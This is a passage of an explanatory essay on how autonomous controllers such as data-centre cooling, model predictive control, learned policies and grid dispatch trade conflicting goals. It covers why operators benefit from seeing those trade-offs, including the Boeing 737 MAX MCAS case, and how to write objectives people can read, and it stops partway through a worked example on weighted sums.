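# Making the trade-offs of autonomous controllers visible to human operators

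## How a controller trades one goal against another

An autonomous controller is software that runs a physical system without waiting for a person to approve each step. It measures the system's condition, calculates what to do next and sends the command to the equipment. Such controllers cool data centres, heat and ventilate buildings, run chemical reactors, steer robots and tune mobile phone networks. A human operator usually watches the system while it runs and can override the controller or take over from it.

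Nearly all of these systems serve conflicting goals. Colder air protects servers but takes more electricity to produce. A chemical plant can produce more by running closer to its pressure limit, which leaves less margin if something goes wrong. At every step the controller determines how much of one goal to give up for another, and the operator typically sees only the result, such as a temperature, a valve position or a bill.

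### Measuring, optimising, acting

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a cooling system used in Google's data centres. Every five minutes, software takes a snapshot from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would change future energy use. The software then picks the actions that minimise energy use while respecting a set of safety limits. A local control system in the data centre checks the commands against its own limits before carrying them out, and the operators can leave AI control at any time.

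A controller on a five-minute cycle makes 288 decisions a day. The pace varies widely between applications. *From Intents to Actions* (Demirel, Soldati and Wang, 2026) gives a range of less than a millisecond to hours for radio networks.

Each cycle starts from new measurements, so it produces a new compromise. If the servers get busier, the balance between energy and temperature can shift five minutes later, even though nobody has changed a setting. Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp (2025), in *Individual Minima-Informed Multi-Objective Model Predictive Control for Fixed Point Stabilization*, point out that real-time operation rules out a human decision-maker, so an automatic rule must select one compromise at every sampling instant. The equipment then receives a fan speed, but nobody can tell from that number alone what the controller gave up.

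### A server hall with two objectives

In an example simple enough to solve by hand, a server hall would sit 5 °C above its target temperature without cooling. Each degree of cooling costs 2 euros an hour. The controller decides only how many degrees, d, the hall stays above target.

An objective is a quantity the controller tries to make small or large. The hall has two, both to be made small. Energy cost follows from the degrees removed:

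energy = 2 × (5 − d) = 10 − 2d euros an hour

The other objective is discomfort, a score for excess heat:

discomfort = 0.4d² points

Because of the square, heat gets worse as it builds up. The first degree above target adds 0.4 points and the second adds 1.2.

Euros and points do not add up on their own, so the designer multiplies each objective by a number, its weight, and adds the results. The outcome is a single score, the weighted sum. *A Homotopy Framework for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization* (2026) writes it in the usual general form, with objectives f and weights w:

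F = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₚfₚ

In the hall, energy has weight 1 and discomfort has weight λ, and the controller minimises

(10 − 2d) + λ × 0.4d²

Letting the hall warm further saves 2 euros per degree and adds 0.8λd of weighted discomfort per degree. The best point is where the two are equal, at d = 2.5/λ. (For λ below 0.5, the formula would put the hall more than 5 °C above target, which cannot happen, so the controller leaves the cooling off.) With λ = 1, the hall sits 2.5 °C above target and cooling costs 5 euros an hour. Doubling λ to 2 halves the excess to 1.25 °C and raises the cost by half, to 7.5 euros an hour.

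In this example, the weight is therefore the number of euros the controller will pay to avoid one point of discomfort. The exchange rate is the amount of one objective it actually gives up for one more unit of another at its present operating point. A degree of extra cooling costs 2 euros and removes about 0.8d points, so the exchange rate in the hall is 2.5/d euros per point. This is 1 euro when d is 2.5 °C and 2 euros when d is 1.25 °C, which are exactly the two weights. Real weights are seldom this easy to interpret, and Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp complain that the fixed weights common in industry "lack an intuitive meaning". The operator usually doesn't set them, either. *A Brief Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023) describes engineers who adjust the weights, run the system and repeat until the behaviour looks satisfactory,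 making assumptions as they do so about what the real decision-makers would prefer.

Every weight picks one option out of many. The options worth considering form the Pareto front, the set in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. On a graph of the hall's discomfort (vertical axis) against energy cost (horizontal axis), the front is a curve that starts at 10 points and 0 euros, where the cooling is off, and ends at 0 points and 10 euros, where the hall is exactly on target. The curve drops steeply and then flattens, so the first euro spent on cooling removes 1.9 points of discomfort and the tenth removes 0.1. Options above the curve are wasteful, such as running a fan into a blocked duct, and the equipment cannot achieve anything below it.

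Raising λ from 0.5 moves the hall along this curve from the warm end towards the cold end. *A Homotopy Framework for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization* describes tracing a front in the same way, by solving the problem for many weights and collecting the solutions. This works for the hall because the curve bulges the right way. *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) notes that, in general, a solution with strictly positive weights always lies on the front, but without suitable convexity, varying the weights may not reach every part of it.

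### When a limit sets the temperature

Designers rarely rely on weights alone. They also set constraints, which are limits the controller must keep whatever the effect on its other goals. Suppose the hall's owner adds a rule that the hall may never be more than 2 °C above target, so d ≤ 2. With λ = 2 nothing changes, because the controller already keeps the hall within the limit, at 1.25 °C above target. With λ = 1 the weighted sum alone would have put the hall 2.5 °C above target, so the controller instead chooses 2 °C, at a cost of 6 euros. The constraint is then active, meaning that the chosen action lies exactly on the limit.

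A second hall has no limit, and its designer chose λ = 1.25. Its optimum is also 2 °C (2.5/1.25), at the same 6 euros.

| Weight λ | Limit | Degrees above target | Energy (euros an hour) | Discomfort (points) | Exchange rate (euros per point) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 2 | none | 1.25 | 7.5 | 0.625 | 2 |
| 1 | d ≤ 2 | 2 | 6 | 1.6 | 1.25 |
| 1.25 | none | 2 | 6 | 1.6 | 1.25 |

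An operator who watches both the thermometer and the electricity meter still cannot tell the last two halls apart, although a preference produced the 2 °C in one and a limit produced it in the other.

The difference shows up as soon as something moves. Let the price of cooling rise from 2 to 3 euros a degree: the hall without a limit drifts up to 3 °C, and the hall with one stays where it is. Or let the operator of the hall with the limit decide that it is too warm and raise λ from 1 to 1.2. Nothing happens, because the weighted sum would still choose a temperature just above 2 °C and the limit still decides. An operator who took the 2 °C for a preference would reasonably conclude that the control was broken. (Optimisation software does compute a number, the multiplier, for how much the score would improve if a limit gave way slightly, but it seldom reaches the operator's screen.)

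### Controllers that plan ahead

The hall example so far involves a single decision with an immediate effect. Real halls warm and cool slowly, so a sensible controller has to look ahead. Model predictive control (MPC) does this by planning over a future period called the horizon. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, describes MPC as a repeating cycle. The controller measures the present state, uses a model to predict how that state would change under different sequences of inputs, and finds the sequence with the lowest cost over the horizon. It applies only the first input in that sequence, then repeats the cycle from the new state.

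Written out for a horizon of n steps, with x for the state of the system, u for the input and v for the forecast of outside influences such as weather or server load, the controller chooses u₀ to uₙ₋₁ so as to minimise

L(x₀, u₀) + L(x₁, u₁) + … + L(xₙ₋₁, uₙ₋₁) + E(xₙ)

while keeping, at every step k,

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, vₖ) and g(xₖ, uₖ, vₖ) ≤ 0

L is the cost of one step and is very often a weighted sum like the one for the hall. E is the cost of the plan's final state, f is the model, and g contains the constraints.

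*Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues, 2018) describes a controller of this kind that ran on a server floor at Google. Every 30 seconds it recalculated fan speeds and valve openings for dozens of air handling units, a problem with about 1,200 variables. Its score added up the squared deviations of temperature and air pressure from their set points and the squared effort of fans and valves, each with its own weight. Only the fans and valves had hard limits, on their range and on how fast they could change. So although Lazic and colleagues aimed to keep temperatures below upper bounds, the controller could accept some temperature error in exchange for lower fan power. The system that Gamble and Gao described, which did much the same job at the same company, instead minimised energy and included safety among its limits.

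Because the controller acts on predictions, the current temperature explains its actions less well than it did in the hall. *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif, 2026) gives the example of a greenhouse with an upper limit of 25 °C. The air is at 22 °C, but sunshine is forecast and the temperature is predicted to reach 28 °C in three steps without cooling, so the controller starts cooling at once. It does this to stay within the limit, but an operator looking only at current readings would see it using energy to cool a greenhouse that is not too hot.

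### Controllers that learned their rule

An MPC controller solves its problem afresh at each step. A learned controller did its optimising earlier, in training. Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, describe its rule for acting, the policy, as an explicit function of the state with adjustable parameters θ:

action = π(state; θ)

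Reinforcement learning, the usual training method, adjusts θ by trial and error, or from recorded data, to lower the expected total of future costs,

c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …

where γ is a number no greater than 1 that can make later costs count for less. Many methods also learn an estimate called Q(s, a): the total to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Much of the literature speaks of rewards to maximise where Reiter and colleagues speak of costs to minimise; only the sign differs.

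The weights are part of the cost or reward used in training. The trained policy maps sensor readings to commands and contains no separate entry for energy or temperature, so changing the balance usually means training again. One exception is a policy that takes the weights as an extra input. Demirel and colleagues built one for radio networks, where a slower program keeps adjusting the weights while the controller runs, so they can change without any action by an operator.

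Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ran a learned controller in a commercial data centre in China. It adjusted fans and valves every five minutes and improved cooling efficiency by 14 to 21 percent over the conventional controllers. The reward subtracted four weighted terms from a constant: the cube of fan speed (fan power grows with the cube), valve opening, and two penalties that rise as air temperatures approach and pass their thresholds. Zhan and colleagues set each weight to the reciprocal of its term's average in the historical data, to give all four terms a similar size, rather than basing the weights on a judgement of how much a degree matters.

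### The trade-off as specified, as computed and as shown in behaviour

An operator who asks how a controller balances energy against temperature could mean any of three things. The *specified* trade-off consists of the objectives, weights and limits that the designers wrote down. In the hall with the limit, that is λ = 1 and d ≤ 2, which reads as 1 euro per point of discomfort. The *computed* trade-off belongs to one particular action. At 2 °C, it is 1.25 euros per point in the same hall, because the limit is active and takes precedence over the weight. The *behavioural* trade-off is the pattern, in records over weeks or months, of how warm the hall was and what that cost.

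A controller's weights can be a poor guide to the trade-offs it makes. In the simple hall, raising λ from 1 to 10 with no limit in force would raise the bill from 5 to 9.5 euros. The effect was much smaller and less consistent when Zhan and colleagues retrained their controller with the weight on excess temperature multiplied by 5 and by 10, and ran each version for six hours at low and at high load on a test rig with 22 servers. At low load, cooling energy was 29.66 percent of server energy with the original weight, 29.37 percent with five times the weight and 30.95 percent with ten times. At high load the figures were 26.89, 27.50 and 26.05 percent, so the version with the heaviest temperature penalty used the least energy. Differences this small may well be noise in six-hour runs, but a tenfold change in a weight should have an obvious effect. Training also held the policy close to actions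 in the historical data, which may have muted the effect. Zhan and colleagues take the result as a sign of robustness, which is fair from a designer's point of view, but it also means that an operator can tell little about what the controller will do from its recorded weights.

A controller may not send the equipment the exact action its policy computes. The controller in the Chinese data centre sent the average of the policy's five most recent outputs to prevent abrupt changes in fan settings.

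A controller's behaviour is also an unreliable guide to its specification. Someone who had only the temperature and energy records of the hall with the limit, taken while prices and load held steady, would infer a weight of 1.25, although the designers set it to 1. Naagarajan and colleagues make the same criticism of methods that infer a controller's objectives from its behaviour, saying that they typically fail to reveal when a limit was driving the action.

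## Why operators should see the trade-off, and the case for hiding it

An operator who cannot tell a preference from a limit can still keep the server hall running, perhaps for years. Showing the trade-off takes work from designers and attention from operators, so it needs a justification. Engineers and researchers offer several, some with much better evidence than others.

### Objectives that no longer match what people want

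A controller can optimise perfectly for the wrong trade-off. Suppose the hall's owner signs a contract with a penalty of 2 euros an hour for each point of discomfort, while the controller still runs with λ = 1 and no limit. It keeps the hall 2.5 °C above target, which costs 5 euros an hour in energy and 5 euros in penalties. With λ = 2, the hall would be 1.25 °C above target and the total would be 8.75 euros. The old weight wastes 1.25 euros an hour, or almost 11,000 euros a year, and the temperature reading doesn't look wrong. If the screen showed "1 euro per point", anyone who knew the contract could spot the mismatch.

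That last condition matters because operators can only check a controller's objectives against what they know of the real ones. They also need a way to get the weight changed. A display also can't show an objective that the designers forgot. In *Switching off*, the control consultant Howard Boder describes how this happens in process plants. A constraint that matters to the operators may be missing from the start or become important later, priorities may change, or a badly set up optimisation may push the plant against the wrong limits. He advises engineers to ask several shift operators during the design which limits they watch and what they do when the plant reaches one.

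### Overriding, predicting and taking over

Process operators can usually switch a controller off, and they are responsible for the plant if they leave it on. Ranjan and Kaisare explain why this decision is hard in *A Testbed for Studying the Interactions between Model Predictive Control and Human Operators* (2020). A correct move by a model predictive controller can look wrong. But during a failure or a disturbance, the move can be completely inappropriate, and the plant sometimes runs in conditions that the designers never considered.

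Seeing the trade-off helps with this only if the operator knows something that the controller does not. Say the hall's temperature sensor drifts and reads 2 °C too high. With λ = 1 and no limit, the controller cools until the sensor reads 2.5 °C above target, when the hall is really only 0.5 °C above it. The screen would still show an exchange rate of 1 euro per point, but the true rate is 5 euros per point. The electricity meter would show a cost of 9 euros an hour where the operator expects 5. The operator could therefore detect the fault from the meter, but not from the displayed exchange rate, which depends on the same bad reading as the controller.

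The 2025 review *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* describes a real case of such a check. Operators who saw a model's predictions often noticed that the predictions did not match the condition of the batteries, so they trusted the system less. The review suggests that the operators may not have known the model's limitations. But if the predictions were wrong, the operators were right to trust the system less.

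Most of the time operators don't need to override anything and mainly want to know what will happen next. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, a study for the nuclear industry, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) argue that operators can rely on automation appropriately only if its behaviour is understandable and predictable. A single exchange rate, such as "1.25 euros per point", is not enough to predict what the controller will do. In the hall with λ = 1 and a limit of 2 °C, the weighted sum alone would choose p/0.8 degrees at a price of p euros per degree of cooling. An operator who knows this, and knows that the limit is active, can work out that the hall will get cooler only once the price falls below 1.60 euros.

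Operators also have to take over when the controller fails. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020), written at the French grid operator RTE, repeats an old warning that automation leaves people with the hardest situations, so they need more skill than before but get less practice.

Chemical Processing's *Study Reveals Advanced Process Control Can Degrade Operator Skills* (2023), an interview with the human factors engineer Dave Strobhar, describes an experiment that measured this loss of skill. James Henry of Lamar University trained engineering students for about three weeks to run a distillation column, then let advanced process control (the industry's term for MPC and similar methods) run it for different lengths of time. After one week of automation, the students had lost about 10 percent of their skill. After two weeks, their accuracy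 had fallen from about 60 to about 30 percent, and it stayed there however long the automation ran. Strobhar expects plant operators to score higher but show the same pattern.

This argument supports giving operators practice, but it only weakly supports visibility, because operators who can see a controller's reasons may still lose the ability to do its job. In 2023 Strobhar's research group was planning to test whether better graphics, simulators and short exercises slow that loss. Some plants switch the controller off for a week at a time, which he considers very expensive training.

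### Records for after a failure

Skraaning and colleagues also ask for traceability, which means that after a failure, the plant's licence holder and its regulator must be able to find out how and why it happened. A log is enough for this, and nobody has to watch it live, but it must contain the weights, active limits and forecasts that the controller used at the time. With only the temperature records of the two halls at 2 °C, investigators would not know whether to question the owner who set a limit or the designer who chose λ = 1.25.

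A live display matters more when the operator will have to answer for the result, because it would be hard to blame someone for failing to stop a trade-off they were never shown. Marot and colleagues insist that responsibility for a critical system stays with its operators, and that any assistant must therefore give them what they need to explain a decision.

### Good controllers that operators switch off

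The most practical argument is about waste. Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues observe in *Model Predictive Control in Industry* (2015) that operators used to single control loops, where one input controls one measurement, often find MPC hard to follow. In their example, two steam pressures in a paper dryer control the paper's moisture at two points, the size press and the reel. When a disturbance pushes both moistures off target under single loops, the first steam pressure brings the size press back to target, but the second reaches its upper limit and the reel stays off target. MPC faces the same limit and makes a trade-off. It lets the paper at the size press end up drier than its target to bring the reel closer to its own.

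An operator who looks only at the size press is likely to think the controller overreacted. Forbes and colleagues warn that operators may switch MPC off whenever they don't understand it, sometimes for the rest of the shift. Other operators leave everything to the controller and blame it for every problem in the process.

Operators can also disable an optimiser less obviously, by narrowing its limits. Boder once investigated a large optimisation scheme at an oil refinery that had stood idle for quite a while. He found that the operators had gradually tightened almost all the upper and lower limits, until the software had no room left to optimise. He has seen this more often than any other problem with such controllers. If operators in the server hall allowed only temperatures between 1.9 and 2.1 °C above target, the controller would be on, but its weight would hardly matter.

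Uptime figures don't capture this kind of disuse. In *Making APC Work*, Sam Dhaliwal notes that a controller can be online and still deliver little benefit. *Best practices improve control system performance*, an old Oil & Gas Journal article, gives average uptimes of 86 percent in one survey and 77 percent in ethylene plants. A controller with no room to move would count as a success in these averages.

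Nobody has established how much of the waste comes from confusion. Boder also lists outdated models, poor tuning and operators who like to run the plant themselves as causes. Dhaliwal blames weak management and maintenance, while Andrew Ogden-Swift, in *Why Closed Loop Optimisation Still isn't Mainstream*, blames the cost and complexity of keeping process models up to date. The best evidence that understanding matters comes from the oil company Saudi Aramco, which had over 100 MPC controllers in 2015. Forbes's co-authors at the company saw clearly better use of MPC at facilities where operators attend basic training and communicate well with engineers. This is an impression from practice, and those facilities may also have better maintenance, which could explain some of the difference. But the remedies are cheap. Besides training, Forbes and colleagues suggest showing where MPC expects to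 take the process and highlighting the limits that keep a measurement off target. In the paper dryer, marking that the second steam pressure had reached its limit would explain most of what happened.

### Seeing into the automation, or through it

Skraaning and colleagues explain that "transparent automation" can mean opposite things. In human factors research, operators see *into* a transparent system, so they can follow its goals, activities, inner workings and performance. In teleoperation and computer networking, users see *through* a transparent system to the task. Someone steering a remote robot arm, for example, should feel that they are handling the object itself, without noticing the technology in between. Suppliers could therefore interpret a contract for "transparent control" differently, with one adding a screen and another removing one. Skraaning and colleagues prefer the word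 "apparency" for seeing into a system, though few people use it.

Their main example of seeing-through design is the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) of the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft's engines are larger than those of earlier 737s and mounted further forward and higher, which changed how it handled when the nose pointed steeply upwards. Boeing added MCAS to make it fly like the older models. When a sensor indicated too steep an angle, the software moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. It did this without alerting the pilots, and their manual did not mention the system. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensors triggered MCAS on two flights, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

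Skraaning and colleagues read this as a deliberate choice. In their view, Boeing took away the means to see what MCAS was doing because it assumed the system would work safely in the background and never need a pilot's help. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's staff report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), contains evidence that the choice was deliberate. Boeing considered a warning light for MCAS failures in 2012 and later dropped it, on the grounds that an existing light for a related system, speed trim, would cover them. A 2014 email about announcing such failures included the question, "after all, what would the crew do?" In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. Within hours the company asked the regulator to let it remove MCAS from the manual,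 and the regulator agreed.

It is less clear whether this omission reflected a judgement about what pilots need. Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive at the time, defended it by saying that the company did not want to give pilots more information than they would find useful. But minutes from 2013 show employees worrying that presenting MCAS as new could mean "greater certification and training impact". Boeing replied that it had repeatedly told the regulator about MCAS and had described it as new. Even so, the minutes suggest that cost influenced the decision at least as much as pilots' workload did.

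The assumption that pilots would cope was also doubtful. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. On the Lion Air flight in 2018, the faulty sensor that triggered MCAS also set off a stall warning and produced false airspeed and altitude readings, so the crew had several other problems to work out. The rejected light might not have helped much, since it was meant to signal that MCAS had failed to activate, but it would have let pilots know that the system existed.

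Unlike an optimiser with several goals, MCAS had one job and made no trade-offs. The pilots needed to know that it existed, that it was acting and how to stop it. The crashes are a powerful argument for showing those things wherever a person may have to counteract the automation, but they provide no evidence that displaying weights or exchange rates would help. An optimiser's failures can also be much harder to notice, as with the hall that wastes 1.25 euros an hour under an outdated weight. The 737 MAX has become so prominent partly because there is little other evidence. *The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency* (2022) notes that the research literature lacks accounts of how real crews fare with automation built on either principle.

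### The case for hiding the trade-off

Skraaning and colleagues think designers can leave some automation hidden, despite the crashes. They point to electronic stability control in cars, which silently corrects for lost traction during braking and steering and saves thousands of lives a year. A driver in a skid doesn't need to know how the system weighs steering against braking. Such well-tested automation leaves people free to do the rest of their job.

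Control rooms already have too much on their screens. Yokogawa's *Too Much Information* quotes an accident report on an explosion that was preceded by alarms every two to three seconds. The designers had given high priority to 87 percent of the system's 2,040 alarms, and investigators found no evidence that anyone saw a vital alarm that went off 25 minutes before the explosion. According to Marot and colleagues, operators of the French power grid supervise everything across dozens of screens, an approach that cannot keep up as the grid becomes more complex. *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools* (Svensson, Borell and Osvalder, 2026) surveyed 15 Nordic grid operators, who regarded automation as essential but were hesitant because of past experience with too many tools. An extra panel showing trade-offs would compete for the same attention. Marot and colleagues also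 list a human bias towards seeking information that does not affect one's actions, and such a panel could easily encourage it.

The speed and size of the plans make the problem worse. The controller on Google's server floor made a large plan every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day, and nobody could review them one by one. A display can only show a summary or a sample, and an operator who approves summaries all day is not really supervising the decisions behind them.

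Showing operators the trade-offs can make control worse. An operator who sees a limit may tighten it, as happened at Boder's refinery, so a few sites let operators change only the essential limits or switch the controller off. Conversely, Marot and colleagues fear that operators will come to depend on persuasive recommendations and lose their expertise.

The case for hiding is therefore strong, but it assumes that the automation will never need the operator's help, and designers can check whether that is true. The automation has to detect its own faults and reach a safe state without anyone stepping in. MCAS did not meet that condition. It relied on one sensor at a time, could activate repeatedly, and left the pilots to deal with any error. An earlier version on a military tanker used at least two sensors, acted only once per activation, and stopped when the pilot pulled back on the stick.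 Skraaning and colleagues wonder whether a hidden MCAS could have been safe with several sensors that had to agree, and perhaps it could. But a controller that hands the system back to a person when it runs into problems has to keep that person informed beforehand.

### Deciding what to show, to whom and when

Designers also have a middle course, which Skraaning and colleagues call translucent: operators learn what they need to know in order to rely on the automation, without a full account of its workings. In 2020 they found no guidance on how to choose between these approaches. The arguments on both sides suggest a procedure that an engineer can apply to one trade-off at a time:

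1. Work out the worst plausible result of a wrong balance. If it is a slightly higher bill, a log that an engineer reviews will do.
2. Ask whether anyone could undo the damage. If not, the people responsible for the goals should approve the weights and limits before the controller uses them.
3. Compare the time before damage occurs with the time an operator needs to notice, understand and respond. Measure the response in a simulator, with a fault that the operator does not expect. If people are too slow, build automatic protection, and show them that the function exists, whether it is acting and whether it has failed.
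4. Check what the operator can do. If they can change a weight, move a limit or take over, show the trade-off next to that control. Otherwise send it to someone who can act on it.

Different people also need the information at different intervals. For monitoring MPC in general, Forbes and colleagues recommend daily to weekly checks by front-line engineers, monthly to quarterly reviews by specialists, and reports to management every three to six months. For the server hall, the procedure might lead to this:

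| What the controller trades off or runs into | Who sees it | When |
|---|---|---|
| The choice of λ and of the 2 °C limit | Owner and control engineer | Before either takes effect, and when prices or contracts change |
| Energy against discomfort, with no limit active | Operator | On request |
| The active limit, when the operator raises λ from 1 to 1.2 | Operator | At once, with a note that λ has no effect until it exceeds 1.25 |
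| A forecast that the hall will exceed its limit | Operator | As an alert, with the time remaining |
| The division of work among individual fans | Control engineer | In a log, once a month |

A trade-off can move from one row to another while the system runs. If a cooling unit breaks down on a hot afternoon, the operator may have only minutes to move work to another hall, so it is no longer enough to show the balance between energy and temperature on request. The display should show it prominently right away and clear it once the unit is running again, so that old warnings do not hide the next one.

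## Writing objectives that people can read

The way engineers formulate a controller's problem largely determines how much of a trade-off an operator can see. If they combine temperature, wear and energy into one score with unexplained coefficients, a display can show little more than that score. Most remedies are easy to apply during design but awkward to add later.

### Goals in the operator's own units

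The server hall already has a fault of this kind, because its discomfort objective is measured in points, while operators think in degrees above target. The software can still use the squared formula, but the objective's name and the number shown on any screen should use degrees.

Objectives should also describe results that somebody wants. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. At least 13 used objectives that reward particular ways of driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. These rewards are hints that can speed up training, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Someone reading the list of objectives can't tell the hints from the goals, so Knox and colleagues advise designers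 to define the two separately and report both.

They also warn about including the same goal twice in an objective. If one penalty covers collisions and another covers repair costs, damage to the car is counted twice, and neither weight shows how much that damage matters.

### Separate numbers, even if the controller adds them up

An optimiser may need a single score, but designers can still keep the separate objectives that go into it. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that has smashed a vase. Asked why it didn't swerve, a robot with one combined objective can report only that swerving would have lowered its expected score by 3.451. With separate objectives, it could report that swerving would almost certainly have saved the vase but made a collision with the family dog 0.5 percentage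 points more likely.

The owner can dispute the second answer in two ways. The robot may have overestimated the risk to the dog, which is a faulty prediction. Or the prediction may have been right, but the owner would have accepted a slightly higher chance of bumping the dog, in which case the weights are wrong. Different people fix these two faults, and the combined score doesn't show which one occurred.

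The same goes for the hall. With λ = 1, cooling it to 1.25 °C above target instead of 2.5 °C worsens the weighted sum from 7.5 to 8.125. Few operators could base a decision on a difference of 0.625. Listing temperature and cost separately would show them that the hall would be 1.25 °C cooler and cost 2.50 euros an hour more.

### Why a weight does not measure importance

Suppose a contractor adapts the hall's software for an American owner. The temperature now arrives in Fahrenheit degrees, but the contractor leaves the coefficient at 0.4. One Celsius degree is 1.8 Fahrenheit degrees, and the formula squares it, so the penalty grows by a factor of 1.8² = 3.24:

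discomfort = 0.4 × (1.8d)² = 1.296d²

With λ = 1 and no limit, the optimum moves from 2.5 °C to about 0.77 °C above target, and the bill rises from 5 to about 8.46 euros an hour. Nobody changed a priority, and both objectives still have a weight of 1. To keep the old behaviour, the contractor would have had to lower the coefficient to about 0.123.

Stating the exchange rate in points would not expose the mistake, because it would still be 1 euro per point. The points themselves have changed. The rate has to be in units that exist outside the software, such as euros per degree. The most that the controller will pay for further cooling is 0.8λd euros an hour per degree, which gives these figures for λ = 1:

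| Degrees above target (°C) | Most it pays per further °C of cooling (euros an hour) | The same after the Fahrenheit mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 2.59 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 5.18 |
| 3 | 2.40 | 7.78 |

An owner who has never seen the formula can judge whether 1.60 euros is a sensible price at 2 °C. I would put a table like this in the specification instead of the weights, or at least next to them.

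Some designers avoid the problem of units by dividing each objective by its typical size, much as Zhan and colleagues did in the Chinese data centre. The weights then depend on the period that supplied the typical values instead of on the thermometer's scale. Data from an unusually hot summer would give a different exchange rate between the objectives, again without anyone choosing it.

The numbers assigned to an objective can be arbitrary when it has no natural unit. In *Multi-Objective Decision Making for Trustworthy AI*, Mannion, Heintz and colleagues ask whether a self-driving car that hits a piece of street furniture should lose 10 points, 100 or 1,000,000. Knox and colleagues show how to translate such numbers into something people can judge. They compare three trips: one that succeeds, one that ends in a crash halfway, and one where the car stays parked. Then they calculate how often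 the car can crash before leaving it parked scores higher than driving it.

Suppose a designer awards 10 points for completing a 10-kilometre trip, deducts 40 for a crash halfway and gives 0 for staying parked. Four successful trips cancel out one crash, so driving scores higher than staying parked as long as the car crashes less than once every 45 kilometres, even though a penalty four times the reward looks fairly strict.

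Knox and colleagues could do this calculation for nine published reward functions. Seven gave the trip with the crash a higher score than staying parked. Even the strictest of the nine would have allowed a car to crash 2,000 times as often as they roughly estimated for drunk Americans aged 16 or 17. One of the nine was for a racing game, where crashing matters less. Because a harsh crash penalty early in training may teach the car never to move, Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. This also leaves the true value on record for people to check.

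They also propose expressing every objective in money, so that no weights are needed. This has a precedent, since the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at 11.6 million dollars in 2020. Money is probably the best unit for energy and equipment wear. But Hayes and colleagues note that many people find it unacceptable to merge ethical concerns with economic ones, and those people may prefer a limit.

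### Limits, rankings and weights

One way to sort the goals is to ask the owner how much money would make up for one more degree. If the owner can name a sum, the goal can have a weight, but if no sum would be enough, it should be a constraint. Legal requirements should also be constraints because, as Wohlrab and Garlan (2021) point out in *Defining Utility Functions for Multi-Stakeholder Self-Adaptive Systems*, designers cannot trade them against other preferences.

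A third option is to rank the goals strictly. The controller does as well as it can on the first goal and uses the second only to choose between actions that do equally well on the first. This is easy to explain, but the results can be extreme. If temperature ranked above energy in the hall, the controller would cool it exactly to target for 10 euros an hour, however little the last tenth of a degree mattered. Ranking works better if the first goal has a level that is good enough. With that level at 2 °C above target, cooling the hall would cost 6 euros an hour, as it does with the limit and λ = 1.

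Limits are the easiest to read, but a controller can't always keep them. On a very hot day, the hall might be more than 2 °C above target even with the cooling at full power, leaving the optimiser with no valid solution. Designers therefore often attach a large penalty to breaking a limit. The limit is then really a very heavy weight, and operators need to know both the limit and the penalty for breaking it.

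Power grids are good examples because their operators publish these prices. ERCOT's *Methodology for Setting Maximum Shadow Prices for Network and Power Balance Constraints* (2025) covers the software that calculates how much each generator in most of Texas should produce. The software leaves a line overloaded if relieving it would cost more than a fixed amount per megawatt of overload. This cap is $5,251 for overloads in the grid's present state. For overloads that would follow the failure of a single component, it is $4,500, $3,500 or $2,800, depending on the line's voltage.

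ERCOT translates these caps into prices that people in the business know. Suppose moving a megawatt of production from one generator to another takes only 0.02 megawatts off the line. Relieving the line by one megawatt then means moving 50 megawatts. At the $2,800 cap, the software will do this as long as the second generator costs no more than $56 per megawatt-hour above the first. Once the cost of relieving the line reaches the cap, staff may have to take over by switching lines, starting more generators or preparing to cut off some customers.

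The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) uses penalties to rank constraints. Its *Schedule of Constraint Violation Penalty Factors* (2024) lists a factor for every type of constraint in its dispatch software. When two constraints conflict, the software violates the one with the lower factor. The ranking has to hold even when several lower constraints conflict with a higher one. For instance, the start-up pattern of a fast-starting generator has to outrank both an AEMO instruction to that generator (factor 755) and the capacity its owner has declared available (370) combined. These add up to 1,125, so the start-up pattern has a factor of 1,130, up from 75.

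Even so, the ranking holds only for breaches of equal size, because the software multiplies each factor by the size of the breach in megawatts. If avoiding a one-megawatt breach of the start-up pattern took a four-megawatt breach of declared capacity, the penalty would be 1,130 for the start-up breach and 1,480 for the capacity breach. The software would then breach the start-up pattern, even though that constraint ranks higher.

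### An option that no weights will select

A weighted sum can also rule out a compromise without anybody noticing. Suppose a plant has three operating modes, with scores for cost and risk of (0, 10), (6, 6) and (10, 0), where lower is better. No mode beats the middle one on both counts. If cost has weight w and risk has weight 1 − w, the weighted sums are:

10(1 − w), 6 and 10w

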